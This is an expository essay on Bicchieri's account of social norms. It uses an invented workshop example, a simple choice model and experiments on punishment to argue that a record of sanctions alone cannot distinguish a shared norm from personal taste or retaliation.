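# Why sanctions alone cannot show whether a group shares a norm or its members act on personal preferences

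## What a social norm is and what a record of sanctions shows

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, such as whether to tip, how close to stand to a stranger, and when to return a favour. They do not come from legislatures or depend on courts for enforcement, but people who break one may face gossip, open criticism or exclusion. These sanctions are usually easier to observe than beliefs, but they do not by themselves show that the group shares a rule against the act, because people may also punish an act that they personally dislike.

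An invented example shows where that inference can go wrong. A shared workshop has no written rules about noise, but when somebody plays music, another member often reprimands them. A newcomer who wants to turn on a radio has seen several of these reprimands and asks whether there is an unwritten rule. Perhaps the members think that people owe one another quiet. Perhaps a few of them hate the noise, or one of them is acting on an old grudge. The newcomer would have seen the same reprimands in each case.

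### Bicchieri's definition

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines social norms by what people know, expect and prefer, rather than by what they visibly do. Her definition, given in the first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, applies to a rule, a population and a type of situation. In the workshop, the rule is "play no music aloud", the population is the membership, and the situation is working in the room while others are there. The situation must be one where interests conflict but everyone can gain from restraint. The workshop meets this condition if each member would enjoy playing their own music but would prefer quiet to six radios playing at once.

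The rule is then a social norm among the members if a sufficiently large number of them meet these conditions:

- The member knows that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type. Bicchieri calls this contingency.
- The member prefers to follow the rule on condition that she believes two things. One is that enough of the others follow it (empirical expectations). The other is that enough of them expect her to follow it (normative expectations) or, in an alternative version of the clause, that they expect it, prefer it and may sanction her behaviour (normative expectations with sanctions).

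Knowing the rule includes knowing which situations it covers. Bicchieri gives the example of a norm of revenge that kin groups suspend when a death is proven to be an accident. Similarly, the rule of quiet at the workbenches might not apply at the summer party, and a newcomer who has learned the rule but not this exception does not yet know the norm fully.

An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in the group do. People usually form it by watching others, but sometimes they see only the consequences of what others do, which can mislead them. For example, members who play the radio when alone in the building leave no trace, so the rest may still believe that everyone keeps quiet long after many have stopped doing so.

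A normative expectation is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do. "Expectation" here means more than a prediction. Bicchieri uses the term only when the "ought" states an obligation, not prudent advice such as "you ought to drive on the right if you want to live". Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, describe normative expectations as second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about other people's beliefs. These expectations can be wrong, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that they lead people to conform whether or not the group really agrees.

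The two versions of the clause cover two kinds of people. Some members will keep quiet once they believe that the others think they should, because they find that view reasonable. Others care about that view only if they see a prospect of a reprimand or some approval. Even for them, the definition requires only a belief that enough people may be able and willing to punish breaches, whether or not anyone does.

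The remaining element, the conditional preference, does most to set social norms apart. A member with this preference wants to follow the rule only while she holds the relevant expectations. If she came to believe that the others no longer kept quiet, or no longer expected her to, she would not want to keep quiet.

A member who cares only about her own comfort most prefers to play her music while the others are silent. Her second choice is for everyone to be quiet, her third is for everyone to play, and her last is to sit in silence while the others play their radios. These are the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. *The Rules We Live By* gives a different ranking for a member who follows the norm. She most prefers that everyone be quiet, then that everyone play, then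 that she play alone, and last that she alone keep quiet. Her best choice is now to do what the others do. The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, at least for those who follow it, and either general quiet or general noise can be stable.

One consequence is easy to miss: a norm can exist while nobody follows it. Bicchieri separates the people who have the conditional preference from the smaller group whose expectations are also met and who therefore want to conform. The norm exists if enough people have the preference. If all the members had it and each believed that the others had given up on quiet, the workshop would be noisy and would still have its norm. (The 2014 paper calls a social norm a collective practice that these expectations and preferences sustain, which fits such a case less comfortably. The 2006 wording is the more explicit of the two.)

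The definition leaves open how many people are "enough". Bicchieri treats the number as an empirical matter that varies from norm to norm, and thinks individuals have different thresholds. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest at least a majority, and add that only some people's opinions matter to any given person. They call these people the person's reference network. A newcomer might care a good deal about what the regulars at the next bench think, but not at all about the evening class's opinions.

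Members don't have to think through these conditions before they adjust the volume. Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction, which replaces a vague concept with a precise one, and much norm-following is automatic. The beliefs and preferences are dispositions, and people may notice them only when something goes against them, as when a trusted colleague walks in with a loudspeaker.

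### Other reasons for a quiet room

Members may also keep quiet for reasons other than a social norm. A personal preference, or taste, is a liking or dislike that does not depend on what others do or think ought to be done. A member who cannot concentrate with music on will leave the radio off even if everyone else turns theirs up. Bicchieri compares this to people in Pittsburgh wearing coats in winter. They all expect one another to wear coats, but that expectation is not a reason they do it.

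A personal normative belief is a person's own view of what ought to be done, whatever others think. A group member may believe that playing music in a shared room is inconsiderate, and believe it just as firmly after learning that nobody agrees. Such beliefs can be common without governing what people do. Bicchieri describes a culture where many people condemn corruption, but bribery is widespread and tolerated.

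A descriptive norm requires only the empirical expectation. A member who follows it keeps the radio off because the others do, perhaps assuming they have a good reason, and would switch it on if the others did. He does not think he owes them silence. A convention is a descriptive norm that people actually follow and that solves a coordination problem in which anyone who deviates alone does worse. If wearing earphones in the workshop meant "do not interrupt me", members would use the signal because they want others to understand them, and a member who ignored it would mostly inconvenience himself.

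Reprimands do not rule out these last two, even though on Bicchieri's account people do not punish departures from a purely descriptive norm or condemn someone for failing to use a signal. The reprimands and the quiet may come from different people with different motives. Three members who detest music could do all the reprimanding while the rest keep quiet because everyone else seems to. A convention may also grow into a social norm once breaches harm other people, as reckless driving does, because people then begin to want everyone to comply and to blame those who do not.

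Such mixtures are probably common. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece discusses regular handwashing, which some people practise for their own health and others because they see it as a contribution that members of a community expect of one another. A practice can be partly a matter of independent preference and partly a norm within the same group.

Bicchieri argues that these distinctions matter even when the motives produce the same behaviour, because they would lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. Anyone who wants to predict or change behaviour therefore needs to know which motive is at work. She grants that observation often cannot tell the motives apart, and proposes a test for people who cooperate when they expect others to. It creates a situation that ordinary cooperation never presents. Each person is told that the other player must do the opposite of whatever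 they choose, so one of the two will exploit the other. A benevolent person should accept being the one who loses out if the loss is not too great, but a person who had cooperated only because of a norm has no reason to.

### Sanctions and the record of them

A sanction is a cost or expression of disapproval that one person imposes on another in response to an act. Some theorists include sanctions in the definition of a norm, but Bicchieri writes that social norms ["may not be enforced at all"]. She illustrates this with Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he observed them. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could create a debt by offering help, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. Bicchieri reads this as the avoidance of norms of reciprocity that were still in place. If she is right, an observer could have watched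 for a long time without seeing anyone comply with those norms or commit a punishable breach.

Where sanctions do occur, she distinguishes between knowing that people punish an act and accepting that they are entitled to. Anyone can learn the first by getting into trouble, but the second presupposes accepting the norm. A member who thinks the others' demand for quiet is reasonable will also think it reasonable of them to complain when he breaks it. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood proposed a rival account in 2013 that gives blame a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), this account holds that norms differ from other practices because people hold one another accountable for keeping to them. On that view, the reprimands in the workshop are more central to what a norm is. Even so, a worker could use the same three words to hold someone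 to a shared principle or only to tell him that he is annoying.

Suppose now that the newcomer writes down every reprimand in a sanction record, which lists who sanctioned whom, for which act, in which situation and how severely, but includes nothing about motives or beliefs. An entry might state that on Tuesday afternoon, with four people at the benches, one member sharply told another to turn off his radio. If the newcomer also noted that the speaker added "we don't do that here", the notes would include testimony about the group, which a sanction record as defined here excludes.

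Such a list doesn't include the sanctioner's motive. The member who spoke on Tuesday may have been defending a rule, protecting her own concentration, or retaliating against the man for borrowing her chisels.

A record of sanctions also omits people's expectations. Bicchieri's conditions concern what the people who might follow the rule know, what they believe about the others, and what they would prefer. The entries cover only people who reprimand and people who are reprimanded, so most members may never appear. Their absence doesn't show whether they follow a norm, because, as Bicchieri notes of prohibitions in general, an observer who sees that nobody performs an act cannot tell whether a rule is the cause without finding out what people believe and expect.

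The list also does not show what would have happened if those expectations had been different. The member on Tuesday might or might not have objected if she had believed that everyone else enjoyed the music, and the quiet members might or might not have stayed quiet. A preference for staying quiet is conditional if it depends on such expectations. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that to find out whether expectations have any causal influence, researchers should manipulate them and see whether choices change. Another month of reprimands would not provide that comparison if everyone's expectations stayed the same.

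The clause about possible sanctions seems the most promising place for the newcomer to start, since every entry shows that at least one member was able and willing to impose one. But the clause also requires members to believe that enough of the others expect quiet of them, prefer it and may act on that preference. A reprimand could help to produce this belief in those who witness it, or they could see it as one person's bad temper. To answer the question about a rule, the newcomer therefore needs to know which of the conditions in Bicchieri's definition, if any, a sanction record can confirm.

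## Why one record of sanctions fits three explanations

The newcomer in the workshop is trying to infer why people choose to reprimand others. Economists make the same kind of inference from college enrolments and moves in games, and they have found that many combinations of preferences and beliefs can lead to the same choice. In the workshop, a shared rule, a dislike of music or retaliation could explain the reprimands, and a longer list of reprimands would not narrow these explanations down.

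### How different motives lead to the same choice

The economist Charles Manski (2004) makes the general argument in *Measuring Expectations* that when people do not know how their actions will turn out, their choices depend both on which outcomes they prefer and on how likely they think each outcome is. A researcher who sees only what people chose has to infer both, and usually more than one combination of preferences and beliefs fits the choices.

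He illustrates this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fair divisions. But a proposer who cares only about his own money may also offer half if he expects the responder to reject a smaller share.

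Manski imagines six types of proposer, who combine two preferences with three sets of expectations. A selfish proposer maximises the amount he can expect to take home. A fair-minded one maximises the product of the two players' payoffs, which gives them equal weight. The expectations concern how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Manski's algebra covers any sum of money. With 12 dollars to divide, the best offers are:

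| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $3 | $6 |
| Chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| Chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $6 | $8 |

The selfish proposer in the top row offers 3 dollars because a 75% chance of keeping 9 is worth 6.75 on average, which is more than a certain 6. In the bottom row, the selfish proposer does best with an even split. Four of the six types offer half, so an observer who sees a 6-dollar offer cannot tell whether the proposer is fair-minded. The observer could tell if they also knew that the proposer had the top row's expectations, because only the fair-minded type offers 6 dollars there. Knowing that the proposer had the middle row's expectations would not help.

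Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only the preferences to infer. Manski finds the assumption implausible because people have the same difficulty inferring what to expect as the researchers who study them. The workshop's members, for example, learn about one another largely by watching who objects to what, and if the newcomer can't tell from that evidence which explanation is right, the members may not have been able to either.

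A wrong assumption about expectations can also distort conclusions about preferences. Manski's example is the choice to continue in education. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings.

His own remedy is to ask people what they expect. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2006), in *Actions and Beliefs*, did this with a representative sample of the Dutch population, asking 389 proposers in an ultimatum game how many people out of 100 would accept or reject each possible offer. On average, the answers differed considerably from the responders' actual decisions, but a model that used them predicted the proposers' offers better than one that assumed correct expectations. Proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance also tended to dislike inequality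 more. If preferences and expectations are similarly linked among workshop members, those who most hate music might also be the most likely to believe that everyone else objects to it.

A member who reprimands a colleague also chooses without knowing whether she will get an apology, support from the others or a quarrel. If a norm is involved, her empirical and normative expectations may also affect her choice. The newcomer sees none of these beliefs, so Manski's argument applies to the reprimands at least as strongly as to the offers.

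### A model of the workshop

A small model makes it possible to check how closely the explanations coincide. Suppose that whenever somebody does something at the benches, one other member is in a position to object. Her inclination to reprimand is V:

V = taste × T + retaliation × H + norm × R × E − cost

The letters T, H, R and E each stand for 1 or 0:

- T is 1 if the act is of a kind that she dislikes.
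- H is 1 if the act harms her, in this case by disrupting work that needs concentration.
- R is 1 if the act breaches the rule in question, "play no music aloud".
- E is 1 if she holds both the empirical expectation that enough of the others keep quiet and the normative expectation that enough of them think one ought to.

The weights called taste, retaliation and norm measure how strongly each consideration motivates her. The cost covers whatever discourages her, such as awkwardness or the risk of an argument. Because the model multiplies R by E, the norm adds to her inclination only if the act breaks the rule and she holds both expectations. A personal normative belief counts as taste here because it does not depend on what anyone else does or thinks.

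The probability that she reprimands is 1/(1 + exp(−V)). It is 50% when V is 0 and rises as V rises, but it never reaches 0 or 1, which allows for the effects of moods and distractions. Economists have estimated models of this kind from real choices since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s.

The formula adds an assumption to Bicchieri's account: that a member's willingness to sanction others depends on the same expectations as their willingness to conform. Her conditional preference is a preference for conforming to a rule, and *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes it the same way. A member might stop keeping quiet once the others stopped, but still snap at anyone who turned on a radio. Another might keep quiet for years because of the norm and never reprimand anyone.

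*The Rules We Live By* gives some reason to accept the link. Bicchieri argues that resentment presupposes that someone has violated an expectation one considers legitimate. It makes no sense to resent a computer for breaking down, but it is reasonable to resent a seller who should have known about the fault and mentioned it. A member who no longer thought anyone owed her quiet would have no grounds for resenting someone for playing a radio. The argument covers only reprimands that come from resentment, and people also reprimand one another out of irritation.

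Experiments give the assumption partial support. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?*, paired people in a Prisoner's Dilemma and let them pay to reduce the earnings of a partner who defected. In one of their experiments, 498 participants stated how much they would punish at each of eleven levels of cooperation among earlier players. Of those who punished at all, 33.7% punished more as cooperation became more common, 30.2% punished the same amount, and 19.5% punished less. So about a third of the people who punish seem to respond to expectations about behaviour in the assumed direction. The experiment did not vary normative expectations, because participants considered only what earlier players had done, not what those players thought people ought to do.

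It is risky to infer when a person will sanction others from when she will conform. Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019), in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, measured both in 381 people, in sessions two weeks apart. More than half would cooperate only if their partner did, but these people were no more likely than the rest to punish only if somebody else punished too. The model relies on this inference anyway, because without it the norm explanation would make no definite prediction about how sanctions change when expectations change.

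### The baseline numbers

Suppose that all four variables equal 1 whenever music plays. The member who could object dislikes music, is doing careful work that the music disrupts, and holds both expectations about the rule that the music breaks. For other acts, such as sweeping the floor or borrowing a clamp, T, H and R are all 0. Suppose also that the cost is 3 and the three weights add up to 4.

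If the whole weight of 4 is on taste, V for music is 4 − 3 = 1, and the probability of a reprimand is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. For other acts, V is −3 and the probability is about 5%. If the weight is on retaliation instead, H replaces T in the sum and both probabilities stay the same. If it is on the norm, R × E is 1, so V for music is again 1 and the probability of a reprimand is still about 73%.

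Mixing the three motives can produce the same number of reprimands. Each member could put a weight of 2 on the norm and 1 each on taste and retaliation, which also adds up to 4. Or some members could act only on taste, some only on retaliation and the rest only on the norm, provided that each person's weight is 4. If taste has all the weight, E could even be 0 for everyone, meaning that nobody expects anyone to be quiet, and the newcomer would still hear exactly as many reprimands.

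To calculate these percentages, the newcomer has to count the times music played and nobody objected, which a sanction record as defined here leaves out. But even with that count, the three explanations make the same predictions.

### Too little data and the wrong kind of data

Two explanations are usually compared by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under one divided by their probability under the other. After one reprimand for music, the ratio for norm against taste is 0.73/0.73, which is 1. If the next piece of music passes without comment, the newcomer multiplies by 0.27/0.27, and the ratio is still 1. It remains 1 after a thousand observations, whatever they are. Explanations that give the available data the same probability in this way are observationally equivalent.

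The record therefore leaves a newcomer's initial opinion unchanged. Suppose that before seeing any reprimands, the newcomer gives the norm a probability of 50%, taste 30% and retaliation 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the probability of the record under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Since the record is equally probable under all three explanations, the probabilities remain 50%, 30% and 20%.

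More observations do help with other questions, such as whether the weights add up to 4 or only to 3. If they add up to 3, V for music is 0 and members reprimand it half the time instead of 73% of the time. Ten occasions are too few to tell the two apart, since seven reprimands give a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 to 1 in favour of 4. After a hundred occasions with 73 reprimands, the ratio is about 59,000 to 1.

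Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction between statistical problems and identification problems to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Koopmans asked researchers to imagine that they knew the full probability distribution behind their observations, which in practice they could only approach by observing forever. Anything they still could not determine is an identification problem. Manski explains that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but more of the same kind of data cannot solve an identification problem. Researchers then need stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

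Bayesian methods do not remove the difficulty, although they always produce an answer. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". An analyst can use a model that the data do not identify if she specifies a proper prior distribution for all its parameters, but the data will be uninformative about some quantities, and the distributions of those quantities will be the same after she sees the data as before.

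An analyst's prior opinions can complicate this by connecting what the data leave open to something they settle. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some situations a prior can identify a parameter that the data alone do not. Suppose the newcomer was convinced from the start that a norm makes members reprimand music 73% of the time, while dislike makes them do so half the time. The hundred occasions above would then favour the norm over taste by 59,000 to 1. But nothing in the record supports that conviction, and another newcomer with the opposite conviction would become just as sure that the members were acting on taste.

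A milder version of this can be easy to miss. A newcomer might start with separate opinions about the size of each weight. Learning from the reprimands that the weights add up to 4 would change each opinion, but the relative probability of any two ways of dividing the 4 would stay the same. The changed opinions could still make it look as though the reprimands had revealed something about motives.

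### What the newcomer can learn from the record

The newcomer can still learn from the record which acts draw reprimands, who delivers them, how severe they are and, with a count of the occasions that drew no reprimand, how often they come. Anyone who accepts the formula can also work out the cost and the total weight. The odds of a reprimand are about 2.7 to 1 for music and 1 to 20 for other acts. The natural logarithms of these odds, 1 and −3, are the two values of V, so the cost must be 3 and the weights must add up to 4.

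The record of sanctions is enough for someone who only wants to avoid a reprimand. As long as nothing else in the workshop changes, turning on a radio carries a 73% risk of a reprimand and sweeping the floor a 5% risk, whatever the members' reasons for reprimanding people.

The names in the record also help to rule out one person's quirk. Suppose the newcomer suspects that a single member hates music and that the others object to it only 5% of the time, the same rate at which they object to anything else. Three of those others then each have one chance to object, and all three do. Each reprimand is about 15 times as probable if members of the workshop generally object to music as it is if only one does. Together, the three reprimands favour the general explanation by more than 3,600 to 1. Reprimands between many different pairs of people would similarly be evidence against a private feud.

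That calculation assumes that the members decide independently, but they may not. In their two main experiments, Molleman and colleagues let pairs of people punish a third person and asked each what they would do if the other punished and if the other did not. Of the 584 who punished in at least one case, 43% did so only if the other person did. If workshop members are like this, one irritable man could start complaining and three others could join in, so the record would contain four names even though only he would have complained alone.

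Even independent reprimands from many people do not show that they share a norm, because they may only share a taste, as Bicchieri's coat-wearers in Pittsburgh do. Many people who do careful work may dislike noise, and each might object to a radio without considering what the others expect.

Differences between members do not settle the matter either, because each of the three explanations can account for one man's silence about music as easily as for the others' complaints. He may not mind the music, it may not disturb his kind of work, or he may have stopped expecting quiet from anyone.

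### What a fuller record would add

A more detailed record can narrow down the three explanations. The most useful addition would be whom each act harmed. If some members object to music when they have no work for it to disrupt, retaliation cannot explain those reprimands. The record still would not distinguish personal taste from a shared norm, because these members may dislike music or may think that people ought to keep quiet.

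Recording the cost of each reprimand to the person who gave it does little to distinguish the three explanations, because the cost lowers V in the formula by the same amount under all of them. If speaking up became more awkward and the cost rose from 3 to 5, the rate for music would fall from 73% to about 27% whatever the members' motives were. Costs would help distinguish the explanations only if different motives predicted different responses to them.

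In Li and colleagues' experiments, a cooperator whose partner defected earned 9 points in the first stage, while the partner earned 25. Each unit of punishment then took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the partner, so it narrowed the gap by 2, and eight units closed it. Among cooperators who punished the same amount regardless of what others did, eight units was the most common choice. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that some of them wanted to remove the inequality, and were not simply repaying an unkind act. An observer who did not know how many points each player had earned or lost would only have seen that the punishment was fairly severe.

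Neither addition would reveal what members expect of one another. Economists can estimate both beliefs and preferences from choices, but the methods described in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) require assumptions or information beyond the choices themselves. One method uses an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an observed variable affects one part of a decision but not another. It also needs reliable estimates of the players' beliefs at two values of that variable. Researchers who used this method found that Burger King held biased beliefs, and that assuming unbiased beliefs would have led them to underestimate the effects of competition.

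A similar method might work in the workshop. Suppose a notice on the door changed what members expected of one another but not how much they disliked music or how much it disturbed them. The newcomer could then compare the reprimands with the notice up and with it down. But the newcomer would also need to know what the members expected in each case, which a list of reprimands does not include.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

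The three explanations predict the same reprimands only while dislike, harm and expectations occur together. If one of them changes and the others stay as they were, the predicted rates for music are no longer the same:

| What changes | If members act on taste | If members retaliate | If members enforce a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The members who dislike music leave, and people who do not mind it replace them | 5% | 73% | 73% |
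| The music disrupts somebody else's work and not that of the member who could object | 73% | 5% | 73% |
| Members stop expecting quiet of one another | 73% | 73% | 5% |

The figures for departing members are based on the assumption that replacements work as carefully as their predecessors and have learned the same expectations. But people who like quiet may be the ones joining a quiet workshop, in which case both the preference and the reprimands will continue as the membership changes. Or the regulars may leave before passing the rule on, and the reprimands may stop even though a norm was behind them. In either case, the newcomer would need to know something about the replacements before drawing a conclusion.

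The newcomer can more easily observe how a member reacts when someone else is harmed. For example, a radio may ruin one member's concentration while another is sweeping up, and the newcomer can watch whether the sweeper says anything. Someone who retaliates only for harm to herself has no reason to object. If the sweeper does object, she could be acting on personal taste or a shared norm, and the newcomer would need to study bystanders' reactions more closely to tell which.

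Only a change in expectations distinguishes the norm from both of the other explanations, and a change in one of the two expectations is enough. Members might discover that most of the others play music when they are alone in the building, or that hardly anyone thinks it wrong. In the model, members who were enforcing a norm then reprimand people for playing music no more than for anything else, while members who dislike the music or retaliate for the disturbance keep reprimanding them as before.

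The prediction for the norm depends on the added assumption about sanctioning, so it would be more informative if the reprimands stopped than if they continued. If they stop when only the expectations change, neither taste nor retaliation can easily explain it. If they continue, the members may have been acting from taste or in retaliation all along, or they may still be enforcing a rule they no longer expect anyone to keep. In either case, the newcomer cannot detect the change in expectations by listing reprimands. Somebody has to ask the members what they expect or, as Bicchieri and colleagues advise, change those expectations and see who still objects.

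## Sanctions that come from taste, spite or retaliation

The workshop model has one weight for taste and one for retaliation, but economists distinguish several motives under those two headings. A person with any of these motives may repeatedly punish the same kind of act, give something up to do so, and single out the people who committed it, without considering what the rest of the group does or approves of.

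### Motives that need no shared rule

The simplest motive is a dislike of the act itself. A member who cannot bear music may object whenever she hears it, even if it makes the afternoon awkward, and say nothing to people who are sweeping or borrowing clamps.

People may also dislike being worse off than others. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, express this in a utility function, which states how much a person values each possible division of money:

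U_i = x_i − (α_i / (n − 1)) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − (β_i / (n − 1)) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is the money person i has, x_j is the money person j has, n is the number of people, and each sum runs over everyone except i. The parameter α_i measures how much person i minds others having more than her, and β_i measures how much she minds having more than them. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β_i is no greater than α_i and lies between 0 and 1, so nobody would throw away money just to reduce their lead over others.

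Suppose two people in a group of three have cooperated and earned 24 tokens each, while the third has kept his tokens and earned 44. One cooperator has a utility of 24 − 10α. If she pays 1 token to reduce the third person's earnings by 2.5 tokens, she narrows the gap between them from 20 tokens to 18.5, but falls 1 token behind the other cooperator. Her utility is now 23 − 9.75α, so she gains only if α is above 4. If the other cooperator also pays a token, an α of about 1.3 is enough, even if β is 0.

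She pays to punish him because he has 44 tokens, and according to the formula she would do the same to someone who had won them in a lottery. But an observer would see her punish the one person who did not cooperate.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, call a sanction spiteful if a person imposes it because she places a negative value on the target's payoff, regardless of whether the target behaved fairly or who had more money beforehand. A spiteful person may want others to have less in absolute terms, or less relative to what she has.

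Retaliation depends on how the target behaved. In theories of reciprocity, a person wants to hurt someone who has treated her unkindly, and she may pay to do so even if it doesn't narrow the gap between their earnings.

A member may also reprimand someone today only to have a quiet bench tomorrow. But in *Driving Forces of Informal Sanctions*, an earlier working paper, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher report that punishment for future gains played a negligible part in their experiments, and that people often punished when they had nothing to gain from it later.

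### An experiment that changed the price of punishment

The 2005 experiment tested several of these motives against one another. In its two main conditions, 213 students in Zurich played a Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously, in groups of three. Each player earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected. A player who defected gained 8 tokens and cost each of the other two 12, whatever the others did.

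Each player could then pay to assign "deduction points" that took up to 25 tokens from each of the others. The instructions avoided words such as "punishment". Before learning what the others had done, each player stated how many points she would assign for every combination of their choices. The researchers therefore knew how every player would treat a defector, even those who never met one.

The two conditions differed in what a token could buy. In the high-sanction condition, with 120 participants, a player who spent 1 token took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3.33 from a cooperator. In the low-sanction condition, with 93 participants, 1 token took only 1 token from anybody. The shares of players who punished were:

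| Who punished whom | High-sanction condition | Low-sanction condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punished cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punished defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

The defectors' behaviour in the high-sanction condition is hard to explain as a concern for fairness. About a third of them paid to hurt the cooperators, whose contributions they had profited from without contributing themselves. A defector who disliked inequality would have had no reason to do this, because he was already ahead of the cooperators and hurting them would have widened the gap.

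The change in price suggests what these defectors wanted. When a punisher spends 1 token to remove 2.5 or 3.33 from his target, he loses less than the target does. When 1 token removes only 1, both lose the same amount and the difference between them does not change. Only one of the 46 defectors in that condition punished anyone. Falk and colleagues conclude that the defectors who punished at the lower price were trying to increase the difference between themselves and their targets.

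A simpler explanation is that lowering other people's earnings had become more expensive. Taking 10 tokens from a cooperator cost 3 tokens in the high-sanction condition and 10 in the low-sanction one. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied the amount that each unit of punishment removed, between 1 and 4, and found that people bought less punishment when it was more expensive. Some of the Zurich defectors may have enjoyed lowering other people's earnings, but not enough to give up a token for every token they destroyed. That would still be spite, so the only doubt is about which form of spite they had.

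Nearly 60% of cooperators, by contrast, still punished defectors at the new price, and those who did took an average of 8.0 tokens from each, compared with 8.3 in the high-sanction condition. They spent about two and a half times as much to do almost the same damage.

This result counts against a dislike of inequality as the main motive. In the example of the two cooperators, a punisher who spends 1 token to remove 1 leaves the gap of 20 unchanged and falls behind the other cooperator, so her utility drops by 1 + 0.5α. Even if the other cooperator has already spent a token, spending one herself changes her utility by −1 + 0.5β, which is negative for any β below 1. The formula therefore predicts no punishment in the low-sanction condition, but 28 of the 47 cooperators punished.

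Some people may still have punished to reduce inequality when punishment could do so. The share of cooperators who punished was about nine percentage points higher in the high-sanction condition, and the experiments by Li and colleagues suggested that some punishers wanted to close the gap exactly. The 59.6% is better read as a rough estimate of the share of cooperators who had another reason to punish, perhaps alongside a dislike of inequality.

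Falk and colleagues also tested a theory by Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people compare their own earnings with the group's average or total and ignore what each individual earns. Such a person should punish whoever is cheapest to punish, which in the high-sanction condition meant the cooperators. But 45 of the 73 cooperators punished only defectors, and another 5 punished both defectors and cooperators. Their choice of target is also evidence against spite, since a spiteful person does not care who deserves to lose money. A spiteful person is also unlikely to have cooperated, because that meant giving up 8 tokens so that each of the others gained 12.

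The researchers worried that people might state plans they would not carry out, so they ran the high-sanction condition again with 102 new participants who responded to what the others had actually done. About 70% of cooperators again punished defectors, almost twice as severely. Half of the defectors punished other defectors, and 17.4% punished cooperators. Spite towards cooperators was therefore less common when the choices were real, but only 23 people defected in these sessions, so the percentages are imprecise.

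### Why retaliation and a fairness norm predict the same choices

Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation, which they define as the desire to harm people who committed unfair acts, is probably the most important motive behind sanctions that come from a concern for fairness. That definition contains a standard of fairness, and the experiment does not show whether the standard was only the punisher's own or one she thought others shared.

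Suppose a cooperator believes that most people cooperate in such games and think one should. If she enforces that norm, she punishes defectors at either price and leaves cooperators alone. A cooperator would do the same if she wanted to hurt whoever cost her 12 tokens, was convinced that defection is wrong whatever others think, or found it repellent.

The design cannot separate these motives because every defection harmed both of the other players. No player saw a defection that left her own earnings unchanged, so the results cannot show whether she would have punished one.

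Changing the price of punishment does not separate anger from norm enforcement either. It can test for a dislike of inequality, because a person with that motive has no reason to punish once paying to do so no longer narrows the gap. An angry person and a person enforcing a norm would both still have a reason. They might respond differently to a higher price, but neither theory predicts by how much, and any difference could reflect how strongly they felt.

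As in the workshop, researchers could separate the motives by letting an uninvolved person decide whether to punish, or by changing what participants believed about one another. The Zurich experiment did neither, and it did not measure what participants expected of one another. Its results show that cooperators were willing to pay to hurt defectors, but not whether they would have done so without a shared rule.

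### When people punish those who cooperate

In Zurich, the heaviest punishment fell on people who defected, so an observer who treated the sanctions as evidence of a rule would at least have inferred a sensible one. In other places, the same method can produce a strange result.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, including Boston, Copenhagen, Istanbul, Athens and Muscat. The students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Each token contributed therefore lost the contributor 0.6 tokens but gained the group as a whole 0.6. After seeing the contributions, members could spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent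 took 3 from the target. Nobody learned who had punished them.

As expected, people punished members who had contributed less than the punisher, but they also punished members who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities, such as Boston. In others, people punished these members as harshly as they punished low contributors. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens.

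Herrmann and colleagues think that in most of the cities, revenge is a likelier explanation for antisocial punishment than a rule against generosity, such as "do not give more than the others". Someone who saw only the list of sanctions from a city with a lot of antisocial punishment might infer such a rule. With all 16 cities pooled, the more punishment people received in one round, the more they spent in the next on punishing those who had contributed at least as much as they had. Taken city by city, the effect was clear in seven, weak in two and statistically insignificant in the other seven.

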